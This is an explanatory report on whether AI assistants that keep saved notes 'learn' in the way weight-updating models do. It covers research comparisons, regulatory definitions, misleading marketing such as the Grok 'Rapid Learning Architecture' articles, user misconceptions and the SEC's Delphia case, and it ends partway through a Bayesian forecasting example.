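| Cursor's Composer | The shared weights | All users', pooled | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | Live in March 2026, unclear since the sale to SpaceX |
| OpenAI fine-tuning | A customized version of a model | One customer's | That customer | No new training after 6 January 2027 |
| Copilot Tuning, "tune model" option | A customized version of a model | One organisation's | Colleagues who can use the agent | New tuning paused in August 2026 |
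| Frontier Tuning | Models, skills and control software | One organisation's | Authorised people in that organisation | Private preview announced in June 2026 |
| Engram | An adapter | One team's | That team | In use with partner companies |
| Trajectory | An open-weight model | One customer's product users' | Users of that customer's product | Open to customers |

None of these services gives ordinary consumers their own weights. Engram could in principle train on one person's data, and Biderman hopes to reach individual phones and computers one day. Engram started with teams because they have years of documents and keep them better organized than individuals do.

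## Does a system that only keeps notes learn?

If a company retrains its model on users' reactions, the product learns from them by almost any definition. Researchers disagree about whether an assistant learns when its weights stay fixed and only its notes improve, partly because they mean different things by "learn" and partly because they disagree about how much notes can do.

### The narrow view and the broad view

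The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines continual learning narrowly, as learning that changes a model's weights. On this view, when ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it has looked the name up but hasn't learned it. The Initiative draws the line there because someone can delete a document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

The initiative's definition of continual learning describes a model that "updates its behavior over time as it encounters new observations" without retraining from scratch. The definition doesn't mention weights, so an assistant with saved notes arguably fits it. The initiative rules out such assistants only in a later clarification.

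Letta, a company that builds agents with editable memories, takes the broad view that an agent learns when experience makes a lasting change to its stored text, whereas the narrow view requires a change to the model's weights. Letta calls this "learning in token space". It agrees that the weights of today's deployed models are usually fixed, but argues that an agent's behaviour also depends on its context, so two copies of one model can have different knowledge and skills.

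Some academic definitions of continual learning also don't specify a mechanism. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) describes the field as concerned with accumulating knowledge in dynamic environments. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence.

Under the loosest version of the broad view, any lasting update during deployment counts as learning, including a saved note or a file of instructions. By that standard, a phone learns whenever its owner adds a contact. If learning also requires improvement, someone has to test whether the notes help and with which tasks. For example, a note about how a user spells her name makes the letters an assistant writes for her more accurate, but it doesn't make the assistant a better writer.

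Much of the dispute depends on whether a claim is about the model or the assistant. If only a note has changed, "the model has learned your name" is false on both views, while "your assistant has learned your name" is true on the broad one. A company can therefore truthfully say its agent learns even though the model is the same, but a customer who assumes the narrow view will misunderstand the claim. The definition also affects forecasts, such as the one reported in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, in which Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

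### Five hard cases

| Case | What changes | Narrow view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained cache stands in for a document | Numbers set by training, used in place of text | Unclear | Learning |
| A model adjusts its weights for one input, then restores them | Some weights, briefly | Weights change, but nothing lasts | Not learning |
| A company retrains the search model that selects notes | The search model's weights | The language model doesn't learn | Learning |
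| A company replaces a checkpoint every five hours | The shared weights | Learning, unless it has to be continuous | Learning |
| A company trains old notes into the model | The notes, then the weights | Learning only once training starts | Learning from the first useful note |

The trained cache comes from a method called Cartridges. The cache of intermediate results that a model stores for each token becomes very large when the document is long. A cartridge is a much smaller set of numbers, Z, that training adjusts until the model replies almost as if it had the whole document, D, in its context. Training looks for the Z that minimizes the average, over many practice questions x, of

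KL( p_θ(y | x, D) ‖ p_θ(y | x, Z) )

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals 0 when they are identical. The weights θ don't change. Training sets the numbers in Z, as it sets weights, but the software can remove a cartridge as easily as a note.

Researchers classify cartridges in different ways. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight methods, lists them as changing a small part of the weights. Dorovatas and colleagues group them with memory stores, because each item has its own numbers and can be deleted separately. If ease of removal is what matters, as the Oxford initiative's argument suggests, cartridges belong with notes. But a person can find an error in a note by reading it, which isn't possible with a cartridge.

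By contrast, in-place test-time training, another of the eight methods, adjusts some of the model's weights in response to the current input but restores them before the next one. It therefore retains less from one day to the next than a plain text file does. The narrow view needs a second condition, that the change to the weights lasts.

Whether a product with a trained search model learns from the user depends on whether the search model's weights count. In the Saturday lunch example, an ordinary search ranked the noodle bar above the sister's coeliac disease. A search model trained on feedback about the replies could learn to put health first. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained such a model and tested it on LaMP, a benchmark with seven personalization tasks. The best version improved results by an average of 15.3%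 over a language model without personal data, and by 5.5% over the best earlier methods. If a company kept retraining the search model on users' reactions, some of the product's weights would change with use, but none in the language model.

Cursor's five-hour update cycle raises the question of how continuous learning has to be. Its steps were much like those of an ordinary model update, but it ran more than 300 times as fast as OpenAI's cycle for GPT-4o. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that defends the use of notes, points out that if the gap between releases shrinks from 50 days to an hour, the result is functionally the same as continual learning. Letta counts the live training of Tab, Cursor's smaller code-completion model, as continual learning, but notes that it improves one model for everybody rather than letting an individual agent learn from its own experience.

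The last case may become common. Dorovatas and colleagues propose agents that store experiences as they work and occasionally train the useful parts into the model. Letta also expects companies to move text memories into weights eventually, to save the cost of rereading them. Suppose an assistant saves a rule for formatting Katharyn's invoices on Monday, and on Friday the company trains the rule into an adapter and deletes the note. If the training works, the invoices are formatted the same way before and after the change. On the narrow view, the assistant learned the rule on Friday, although it had followed the rule since Monday.

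### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

The narrow definition would mark an important difference in ability if a model understood new facts better once they were in its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning, then checked whether it could draw conclusions the text didn't state.

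| Facts provided | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities, with the name before the description | The name, given the description | Nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| "femp are more dangerous than glon" and 99 similar comparisons | Whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp | Context better, by a smaller margin |
| "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." and similar pairs | All troff are yomp | Context much better |
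| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories, written with nonsense words | Reversed facts and chains of deduction | Context moderately better |

In the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model preferred names it had seen at the end of a training sentence, whatever the question. Earlier researchers called this the reversal curse. It could also affect a personal assistant. A good model can read a note that Katharyn's manager is Priya and work out whom Priya manages, but a model with an adapter trained on that one sentence might only be able to answer who Katharyn's manager is.

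The advantage of context had limits. In the articles test, context helped very little when the model had to infer everything else about a category from the larger group it belonged to. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on syllogisms with the facts in context than after fine-tuning. In a separate test with an invented mathematical procedure, context usually worked better with few examples, but adding more improved only the fine-tuned model.

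Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two methods. They put the facts in a model's context, asked it to write out reversed statements and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than one given the original facts in context.

These results don't support the idea that knowledge in the weights is always deeper. They also show notes working under the best conditions, because the relevant facts were nearly always in the model's context, whereas a memory feature has to find them first. Even then, the researchers included only an eighth of the documents from the largest datasets, because the model began to confuse facts in longer contexts.

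*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) compared two ways of using personal data on LaMP's seven tasks, retrieval and a separate adapter for each user. Compared with a model without personalization, retrieval improved results by an average of 14.9%, adapters by 1.1%, and both together by 16.0%. Adapters worked better for users with more data, so their small average gain may partly reflect how little most users had written.

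Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) still cites delays and limited context length as reasons to compare retrieval with adapters. In Deng's tests, retrieval worked better for facts and, on one model, adapters worked better for style.

### Learning one task after another

An assistant in use doesn't get all its facts at once. It meets new tasks in succession, and some of what it learned earlier becomes false. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested methods under these conditions, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. After each stage, a method could rewrite the model's instructions, change its weights or add a trained component, and the researchers then tested it on every stage. They measured forgetting as

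BWT = [ (R_K,1 − R_1,1) + (R_K,2 − R_2,2) + … + (R_K,K−1 − R_K−1,K−1) ] / (K − 1)

where K is the number of stages and R_i,k is the accuracy on stage k after the update at stage i. If a model scores 60% on the first of two tasks right after learning it and 45% after learning the second, BWT is −15 points.

One sequence of tasks went from using tools to financial questions and then to biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. The model lost the skill even though its weights never changed, because GEPA had rewritten the text that the skill depended on. SDFT, a training method that keeps the model close to its previous version, was the only method that finished at or above its starting accuracy on all three tasks.

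The order reversed in a test on changing facts. The researchers took four versions of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and tested the model on facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. GEPA did best on the new facts, though its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15. The reinforcement learning method GRPO learned some of the new facts without a similar drop, but it did badly on another test, predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was noisy.

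Notes helped most clearly in a test with linked steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger agent's successful examples raised its success rate on three-step tasks from zero to 40.0%. Both improvements shrank on longer tasks, and almost every attempt at ten-step tasks failed.

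The study concludes that methods based on prompts alone are insufficient in most of these conditions. This is reasonable evidence against relying on a single block of instructions, but weaker evidence about current commercial assistants. The main tests used a small model with its reasoning mode off, and Lampinen and colleagues found that a small model gets less out of its context. GEPA also optimized its text for the current stage, with no reward for preserving old skills. A memory system that kept its old notes in separate files could have restored them, which is one of Letta's main arguments for text.

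### Notes now, better weights later

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes two things: a few short memories, which the software loads every time, and detailed documentation, which the model can search when needed. If the context window holds W tokens, the current task needs T of them, and the model does n tasks a day with m tokens of new memories each, the memories fill the window after

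(W − T) / (n × m) = (1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

The essay predicts that by the time the memory space is full, the company will have released a better model, which can compress the old memories and carry on. The space would last 500 days if the system added 1,000 tokens of memories a day instead of 10,000.

The notes would fit by this calculation, but the model might not follow instructions well with so many loaded, a problem Anthropic has found. The notes would also take up a lot of memory. In an older 7-billion-weight design that stores about half a megabyte per token, 500,000 tokens of notes would need about 260 GB for each user with a request in progress. Newer designs need less, and according to the essay, most details would probably go into the documentation instead.

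The essay also proposes training models to write better notes. A model would do a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would then use them on another task. The reward would depend on how well both did their tasks, with a penalty for long notes. About 10% of the later tasks would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes, a skill many models lacked in PersistBench. The essay's author hadn't tested this, but Anthropic's *Pokémon* experiments, in which newer models kept fewer and more useful files, are consistent with the prediction that note-taking will improve.

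The essay says that notes can supply information, but that general ability should come from the next model. Its claim that notes can substitute for learning on the job therefore depends on the company still changing the weights every few months.

Some skills are hard to put in notes. A commenter on the essay argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't become as good as the best human players that way. The author replied that a model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, so that each new copy would play better than the last. Such notes might work for a new office procedure, but strong chess players rely on recognizing patterns they would struggle to describe.

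### Byrnes's linear algebra test

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that notes can support open-ended learning. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) uses AlphaZero as its example of "real" continual learning. AlphaZero started with random weights and had no expert games to copy, but became an expert at board games by playing against itself, with each improvement building on the last. Byrnes argues that no set of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

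In a discussion below the post, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Suppose a company trains a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then puts several textbooks on the subject into its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, for these reasons:

- The concepts depend on each other. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication.
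- A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on earlier ones. This limits how many new concepts it can work out in sequence.
- When the model writes a token, the weights stay the same. It then has to make sense of the textbooks again from the beginning.
- Any notes it writes are more text of the same sort, so it won't understand them either.

As a human student studied the same books, the connections in their brain would gradually change, and after a few weeks they would understand a sentence that had been meaningless to them.

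The last step is the most doubtful. One commenter pointed out that a model can write down a conclusion from its final layers and then read it with its first layers when it produces the next token, so a long chain of reasoning can contain many more steps than the model has layers. If the model explained matrices well enough in terms it already understood, it might have enough layers left to make progress on eigenvectors. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations. But a model might write explanations that suit its own early layers better than a textbook's do, and reinforcement learning could train it to write them. The commenter accepted that current models weren't good at this.

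Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. Lampinen and colleagues' nonsense articles were a very small version of it, since the model had to reason about 110 unfamiliar categories from text alone. It did better with the articles in its context than after training on them, which is evidence against the simple claim that understanding must be in the weights. But the articles followed the structure of real animals and objects, so the model could use familiar ideas under new names. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did much worse with the facts in context, as expected if Byrnes is right.

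Byrnes's post takes its title from a related argument. A language model could be trained to predict the moves of a program that is learning an Atari game, from its first random attempts to expert play. The trained model might copy a beginner or an expert, but to reproduce the learning, it would have to imitate millions of updates to the other program's weights while its own weights stayed fixed. Byrnes accepts that models can imitate a few such updates in context, and the disagreement is about how many they can imitate.

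Even if Byrnes is right, many jobs don't require someone to develop a new field. The commenter made this point about AI research, where a model has already learned the relevant mathematics and programming in training. Byrnes's argument also doesn't depend on what people call learning. When another reader asked whether an agent that saves a favourite colour in a database is a continual learner, Byrnes said this wasn't what the post meant by "real" continual learning, but added, "Call it whatever you want."

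### Where regulators draw the line

Regulators need an answer to this question because a product that changes after approval may need another review. In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones. A locked algorithm doesn't change with use and gives the same result each time it receives the same input. The FDA's examples include static look-up tables. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce a different output afterwards.

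Suppose a hospital assistant with fixed weights saves a note about how a doctor likes to see test results, and the note changes its later summaries. If the memory store is part of the device, the device has changed with use and isn't locked. A manufacturer could answer that the note is part of the input, so only the input has changed. The FDA's wording doesn't settle this. The wording also fits language models poorly, since a model that samples its replies at random can give two answers to the same question even with no memory.

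The EU's AI Act also describes what a system does, not where the change is stored. Under its definition, an AI system may have "adaptiveness after deployment", which the preamble explains as a capacity for self-learning that allows the system to change while in use. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Under Article 43, these systems don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the time of the first one.

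The Oxford initiative argues that the Act, like other current frameworks, assumes a clear line between development and deployment. But these two articles show that the drafters expected some systems to keep changing, though neither specifies whether a system with fixed weights can "continue to learn". The purpose of Article 15 favours the broad view, that it can. A recruitment agent might rank graduates of one university highly and record that recruiters usually interview the people it ranks highly. If it later rewrites its notes and treats those interviews as proof that the university's graduates are better, it will rank them higher still. The bias grows through the sort of feedback loop that Article 15 addresses, even though the weights never change.

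## How announcements and press reports describe these features

On the broad view of learning, an assistant that keeps useful notes does learn, so a company can truthfully advertise a product that learns even if the model's weights never change. But customers can't tell what they are getting unless they know which mechanism the company means. Many announcements explain the mechanism somewhere on the page, but the slogans people repeat usually leave it out.

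### From repeated information to a whole life

When OpenAI first announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it made the modest claim that remembering past chats "saves you from having to repeat information". Gaertner (2026) argues in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that over about four months in 2025, companies stopped promising to remember information and began promising to remember the person.

In January 2025, Meta said it wanted to build one of the most personalized assistants ever. The next day, a TechRadar headline called it "the friend that remembers everything about you". In February, Google promised Gemini users "no more starting over from scratch". On 4 April, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, wrote in the company's *Your AI Companion* that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Six days later, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past conversations. Its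 chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this pointed to "ai systems that get to know you over your life", as TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) reported. At the end of April, Meta (2025) launched an app "built to get to know you".

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of notes, and by April 2025 it could draw on all of a user's past chats, so the bigger claim partly reflected a bigger store of text. But the wording also shifted from saving users from repetition, which only requires a record, to getting to know them. Getting to know someone normally changes the one who does it, so a reader could easily conclude that the model itself was adapting to them.

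Gaertner's history is slightly too simple. OpenAI was already telling business customers in its 2024 announcement that memory could "learn your style and preferences". It also kept the modest pitch. In April 2025, it began a notice to ChatGPT users by promising that they wouldn't have to repeat themselves as often, then invited them to change what ChatGPT "knows about you". Two months later, it said the free version of memory offered "short term continuity" and the paid version a "longer term understanding of the user". The paid version presumably draws on more history, but "understanding" makes it sound like a different kind of ability.

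Altman went further in a May 2025 talk, which Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025) summarizes as a vision of a service that remembers the user's entire life. Gaertner quotes one phrase from the talk, "your life just keeps appending". Appending means adding to the end of a text or list, so even this vision sounds more like a growing record than a changing model.

Google's March 2026 import tool shows more clearly that these memories are stored as text. It gives the user a prompt to copy into another company's assistant, which writes out what it has stored, and the user pastes the result into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the pasted text includes a description of itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. Users can't copy model weights between two companies' chatbots this way. If Katharyn moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, she could bring the spelling of her name with her because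 it was stored as text.

### The slogan and the mechanism on one page

In several announcements, the claim that a product learns appears within a few paragraphs of a description of how it works. For example, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, from August 2025, presents Gemini as an assistant that "learns and truly understands you".

| Announcement | What it promises | What it describes |
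|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024, to business customers | Memory can "learn your style and preferences" | ChatGPT remembers preferences and applies them to later tasks |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Copilot remembers "who you are" | Copilot notes preferences and builds a "richer user profile" |
| Google, August 2025 | Gemini can "learn from your past conversations" | Gemini refers to past chats |
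| Anthropic, on memory for agents | Agents "learn from every session" | Claude keeps memories as files, which developers can export |
| Anthropic, May 2026, on dreaming | "Self-improving agents" | A scheduled process reviews sessions and rewrites the memories |

OpenAI's offer to businesses is the clearest case. In the same passage, the company says that memory can learn a worker's style and that OpenAI excludes the workspace's memories from training, so "learn" can't mean training there. Google also separates the two when it says it won't use temporary chats to personalize Gemini or train its models. If personalization were a form of training, Google would have no reason to list both.

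Suleyman writes in his letter that there will be "as many different Copilots as there are people using them", which could be misread to mean that each person gets a separate model. The product description further down the page mentions only a profile and a dashboard where users can choose what Copilot remembers.

Anthropic says that agents learn, not that Claude does, which is fairly accurate because an agent includes its files as well as its model. One customer quoted in the announcement said that memory had let it put "continuous learning" into production, and that this learning stayed under its control because the memories were observable and limited to its own workspace. It would be harder for a company to claim the same of changes to a model's weights, which nobody can read like a file.

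"Self-improving" is a stronger word. A dream can make an agent better at its job, but the developer has to set it up, and a separate process rewrites the agent's notes. The model that rewrites them doesn't get better at rewriting, although it may start the next job with better notes. On the same page, Anthropic says that agents can "self-correct" with another feature, called outcomes. A separate grader checks an agent's work against the developer's criteria and sends it back if it falls short. That process can finish within a single task and save nothing for later tasks, so "self-improving" and "self-correct" describe quite different processes, though neither changes the model's weights.

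The companies have a good defence for using "learn", because it was an ordinary English word long before anyone trained a neural network. A hotel that notes on a card that a guest wants a ground-floor room can reasonably say it has learned the guest's preference, even if every receptionist forgets it. Few customers would be better informed by a headline about context windows, and those who want the details can find them in help pages such as OpenAI's.

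This works best for Anthropic's announcements, because developers have to read the documentation to use the product. It works less well for consumers, who can use a memory feature for years without opening a help page. It also depends on the company having published an explanation.

### Grok 4.20 and the "Rapid Learning Architecture"

In February 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote that Grok 4.2 (also written Grok 4.20) "is able to learn rapidly", so there would be weekly improvements with release notes.

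Musk could have meant several things. xAI might have been retraining the weights on people's use of Grok, as Cursor did with Composer. Its engineers might have been reading complaints and releasing a corrected version each week, or changing the instructions and software around the same model. Weekly release notes are consistent with all three, though companies usually write such notes for versions their staff have prepared and released.

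By mid-March, some websites had adopted the most dramatic interpretation. Build Fast with AI's *Grok 4.20 Beta Explained* (2026) said that a "Rapid Learning Architecture" let the model update its own capabilities every week from real-world use, and predicted that each week of use would make the model better "without a version update". Yet the same article gave a build number for one variant, 0309, and listed five fixes in the second beta, including better display of scientific text, which is how ordinary software releases are described.

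*Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), published by the Tesla accessories shop Basenor, repeated the name "Rapid Learning Architecture" and added that xAI was building the update mechanism "into the model itself". The article rated its confidence as high, saying that Musk had confirmed the story and xAI's documentation supported it, but its three listed sources are all posts on X. According to the article, Musk had confirmed that major upgrades were arriving weekly and had asked users for feedback, but neither point shows that the model was updating itself. Neither website quotes anyone at xAI using the name.

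xAI's *Grok 4.20*, the model's page in the developer documentation, doesn't mention such an architecture or any learning from use. It gives the model's name as grok-4.20-0309-reasoning, where 0309 is apparently a date, 9 March. It also lists 15 aliases that lead to this version, including grok-4.20-beta and several that end in "latest". Two of them contain an earlier date, 0304, so a program that asks for the 4 March version now gets the 9 March one. Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent in OCI Generative AI* (2026), published on 24 March, offers Oracle's cloud customers three Grok 4.20 models, all with 0309 in their names.

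The four questions from the start of this report show how much the websites added. Cursor's account of Composer is included for comparison.

| Source | What changes | Whose data causes it | Who receives the change | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's post | Not stated | Not stated | Grok's users, by implication | Weekly |
| The two websites | The model's capabilities | All users' | All users | Weekly |
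| xAI's documentation | A dated version replaces an earlier one | Not stated | Developers | When xAI releases a version |
| Cursor's account | The shared weights | Users' reactions, pooled | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | About five hours |

The documentation is good evidence that xAI supplied Grok 4.20 to developers as a series of versions, and moved developers to a newer version by redirecting the old names. If the model had been changing continuously, a date in its name would have been of little use to developers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the page doesn't include a promise, like the one Anthropic makes for its model IDs, that the weights behind a dated name stay fixed.

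The documentation also leaves two large gaps. It covers only the service for developers, and people who used Grok in the app may have received other versions, perhaps every week. It doesn't describe the training data either, so xAI could have trained the 9 March version partly on conversations from the weeks before. In that case Grok would have learned from its users, but through a new snapshot that xAI trained and released. That is different from a model that rewrites itself while people use it, and Musk's sentence is too vague to support that claim.

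### Five kinds of blurring

The Grok articles invented a component, but most misleading descriptions only leave something out. For example, after Google's August 2025 announcement, Winsome Marketing published *Google's Gemini Now Learns From Past Conversations*. Google had announced that Gemini would refer to a user's old chats to personalize that user's replies, and that Google would use a sample of uploaded files to improve its services for everyone. Readers could take the headline to mean either use, because it leaves out who benefits from the learning.

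| Kind of blurring | Example | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous verb | Google: Gemini can "learn from your past conversations" | Whether Gemini looks up old chats or Google trains on them |
| An omitted beneficiary | Winsome Marketing: "Gemini Now Learns From Past Conversations" | Whether one user gets better replies or everyone does |
| An omitted delay | OpenAI: it may use chats and memories "to improve our models for everyone" | Whether the improvement comes tomorrow or with a later model |
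| A biological metaphor | OpenAI and Anthropic: "dreaming" | Whether the process changes the model, as sleep changes a brain |
| An invented component | Build Fast with AI: the "Rapid Learning Architecture" | Whether the component exists |

The omitted delay matters because OpenAI also promises on the same page that people will notice memory getting better the more they use it. That promise is about saved notes, but someone who reads both statements could expect their corrections to improve the model within days.

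Readers can clear up the first four kinds by reading further. Winsome Marketing explains in its second paragraph that Gemini refers to past chats, and both companies define dreaming where they introduce the term. An invented component is worse, because further reading leads to more articles that repeat its name. The name is also more convincing than the vague statement it came from, because it sounds more precise.

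Some reports describe these features both briefly and clearly. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, Willison explained that ChatGPT's standing instructions included a tool called "bio", which the model used to write notes that appeared in the context of later conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT* explained that the assistant combined information from past chats with its existing memory database. When the latest version of "dreaming" began reaching paying users in June 2026, Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) accompanied the metaphor with OpenAI's definition, which is that ChatGPT curates memories in the background by referring to the chat history.

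Two reports on Microsoft's April 2025 event used different verbs for the same Copilot feature. GeekWire wrote that Copilot could retain details such as a user's favourite foods and recall them in later conversations. TechRadar's *I didn't care about Copilot* repeated Microsoft's claim that Copilot could "learn who you are deeply". Only GeekWire's readers could work out from the description that Copilot was keeping a record.

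Advice for users can explain the controls clearly while repeating the marketing. Gaertner describes a July 2025 newsletter by Meagan Rochelle for women "tired of re-explaining your life to ChatGPT". It explained where to find the memory setting, how to delete memories and when to use a temporary chat. It also suggested telling ChatGPT to remember that the reader was a working mother with two children and a creative business. Readers who followed these instructions would probably understand the mechanism better than those who had read only Altman's post.

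### What users believe

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two opposite mistakes. Some people think a model learns from their chats and remembers them, while others think it keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Both groups confuse the model with the product around it. Lin suggests asking where the product stores the information and how it reuses it, instead of asking "does the model remember me?"

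The largest of the recent studies, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), screened a sample of 3,270 UK adults, chosen to be representative, and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 53.8% didn't know that companies could use their data to improve a model, 35.8% knew, and 10.5% didn't believe that companies did so. Asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% weren't sure and 14.1% knew that they could. The survey took place in June and July 2024, before most of the slogans above, so awareness may have changed since.

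In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, almost all participants assumed that companies used their chats. Seventeen thought their conversations went to the chatbot's owner for purposes such as model training, personalization and security. Fifteen thought the company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. These women had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, and may have thought about their data more than most users. They were right that companies can use chats in several ways, but someone who groups training with personalization may not realize that each can happen without the other.

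Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked more directly how people thought memory worked. They interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT, and found four kinds of answer:

- Memory lasts only as long as one conversation. Some people who believed this opened a new chat to clear the assistant's context when it got stuck.
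- Memory is further training. One participant wondered whether the company relabelled old chats and put them into the model, and worried about private data ending up there.
- Memory is a process that selects or summarizes information. One participant described the model extracting the important points and putting them in a separate store, which is close to how saved notes work.
- They didn't know. An AI researcher in the group had never used the feature.

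Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people gave each answer, and a sample of 18 young, mostly well-educated people can't show how common each belief is in the population. The first answer is correct for a product with no memory feature, and the training that worried the second group does happen on many personal accounts, though through a separate process.

Some people also know that a product can remember information about them but don't know about the features that control this. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of how personal information affects the software that AI helps to write, found that 15 of 20 participants knew ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another, but only 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. This weakens the defence that the help pages explain everything, since people won't look up a feature they don't know exists.

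People can also feel that an assistant is learning when it has hardly improved. *PAIR* (2026) tested an AI companion that tries to read its user's emotions. Participants rated it an average of 5.37 out of 7 for learning over time, but its errors in judging how positive or negative they felt did not decline statistically significantly over the days of the study. The result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.087), so a real improvement is possible. In interviews, participants connected personalization with being able to return to earlier subjects, such as a new habit of going to a café after work. Nine said that their corrections didn't last or that they eventually gave up correcting it.

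*Tailored to you* (2026) compared participants who used a chatbot with memory with a control group whose chatbot didn't personalize its replies. Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose over the sessions by a small but statistically clear amount, and just as much in the control group. Participants may have become better at asking questions or grown used to the chatbot. Either way, a user's impression that an assistant has improved is poor evidence that it has learned anything about them.

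None of these studies tested whether slogans cause the mistaken beliefs. An experiment could show one group the phrase "learns from you" and another "saves notes about you", then ask both groups what they thought had changed. The wording is a plausible cause of the confusion, but so is the experience of talking to something that answers like a person.

Institutions can also blur the differences between these mechanisms. Lin examined publishers' rules on AI, including the American Psychological Association's warning to authors that the organization running an AI tool would probably have access to whatever they entered. The warning is sensible, but Lin objects that it treats every product alike, when one may delete a chat within days and another may keep it for training.

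### The Delphia case

Vague wording is usually legal, but regulators can take action against a company that falsely claims to use customers' data in its AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto. Delphia had told clients that it used their collective data "to make our artificial intelligence smarter", so that it could predict which companies and trends would succeed. The SEC found that Delphia didn't have the AI capabilities it had claimed.

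Delphia's official brochures said that its investment decisions were more accurate because of what it learned when people connected their social media and bank accounts or answered its questionnaires. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Charges Investment Advisers with Making False and Misleading Statements* (2024), the firm sometimes collected some client data but never used it in its investing algorithms. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Enhanced Scrutiny Around “AI Washing”* reports that Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in July 2021 that it hadn't used any client data or built an algorithm to do so. Similar claims stayed on its website until August 2023.

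Delphia settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, accepting a censure and paying a $225,000 penalty. A second adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 over other false claims about AI, including that it was the first regulated AI financial adviser.

The Delphia case doesn't settle whether keeping notes counts as learning, because Delphia hadn't used the data in its investing. An assistant that saves Katharyn's spelling and uses it in her next letter does use her data, so a company that says its assistant "learns" from her has a defence that Delphia lacked. The SEC also relied on rules for investment advisers, including one that bans untrue statements of material fact in their advertisements. A chatbot company would usually face general consumer protection law instead, and a regulator would have to consider what ordinary customers took the claim to mean.

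Delphia promised that many clients' data would improve one shared system. Private notes on each client wouldn't fulfil that promise, however useful they were to that client, because nothing learned from one person would reach anyone else. A chatbot company that only kept separate notes on each user would be much closer to Delphia's position if it advertised a model made smarter by all its users than if it promised to remember a customer's name.

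## What forecasters and safety teams get wrong when they misread the mechanism

A customer who thinks "learns from you" means that the model is changing may be disappointed with a product. A forecaster who makes the same mistake might conclude that a company has solved a hard research problem. A safety team might discard test results that still hold, or rely on results for a model that the company has replaced.

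### How far a slogan should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain developer will ship online training within a year, meaning a loop that keeps updating a deployed model's weights from recent use. The developer then advertises an assistant that "learns from you". Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) / [P(E | W) × P(W) + P(E | not W) × P(not W)]

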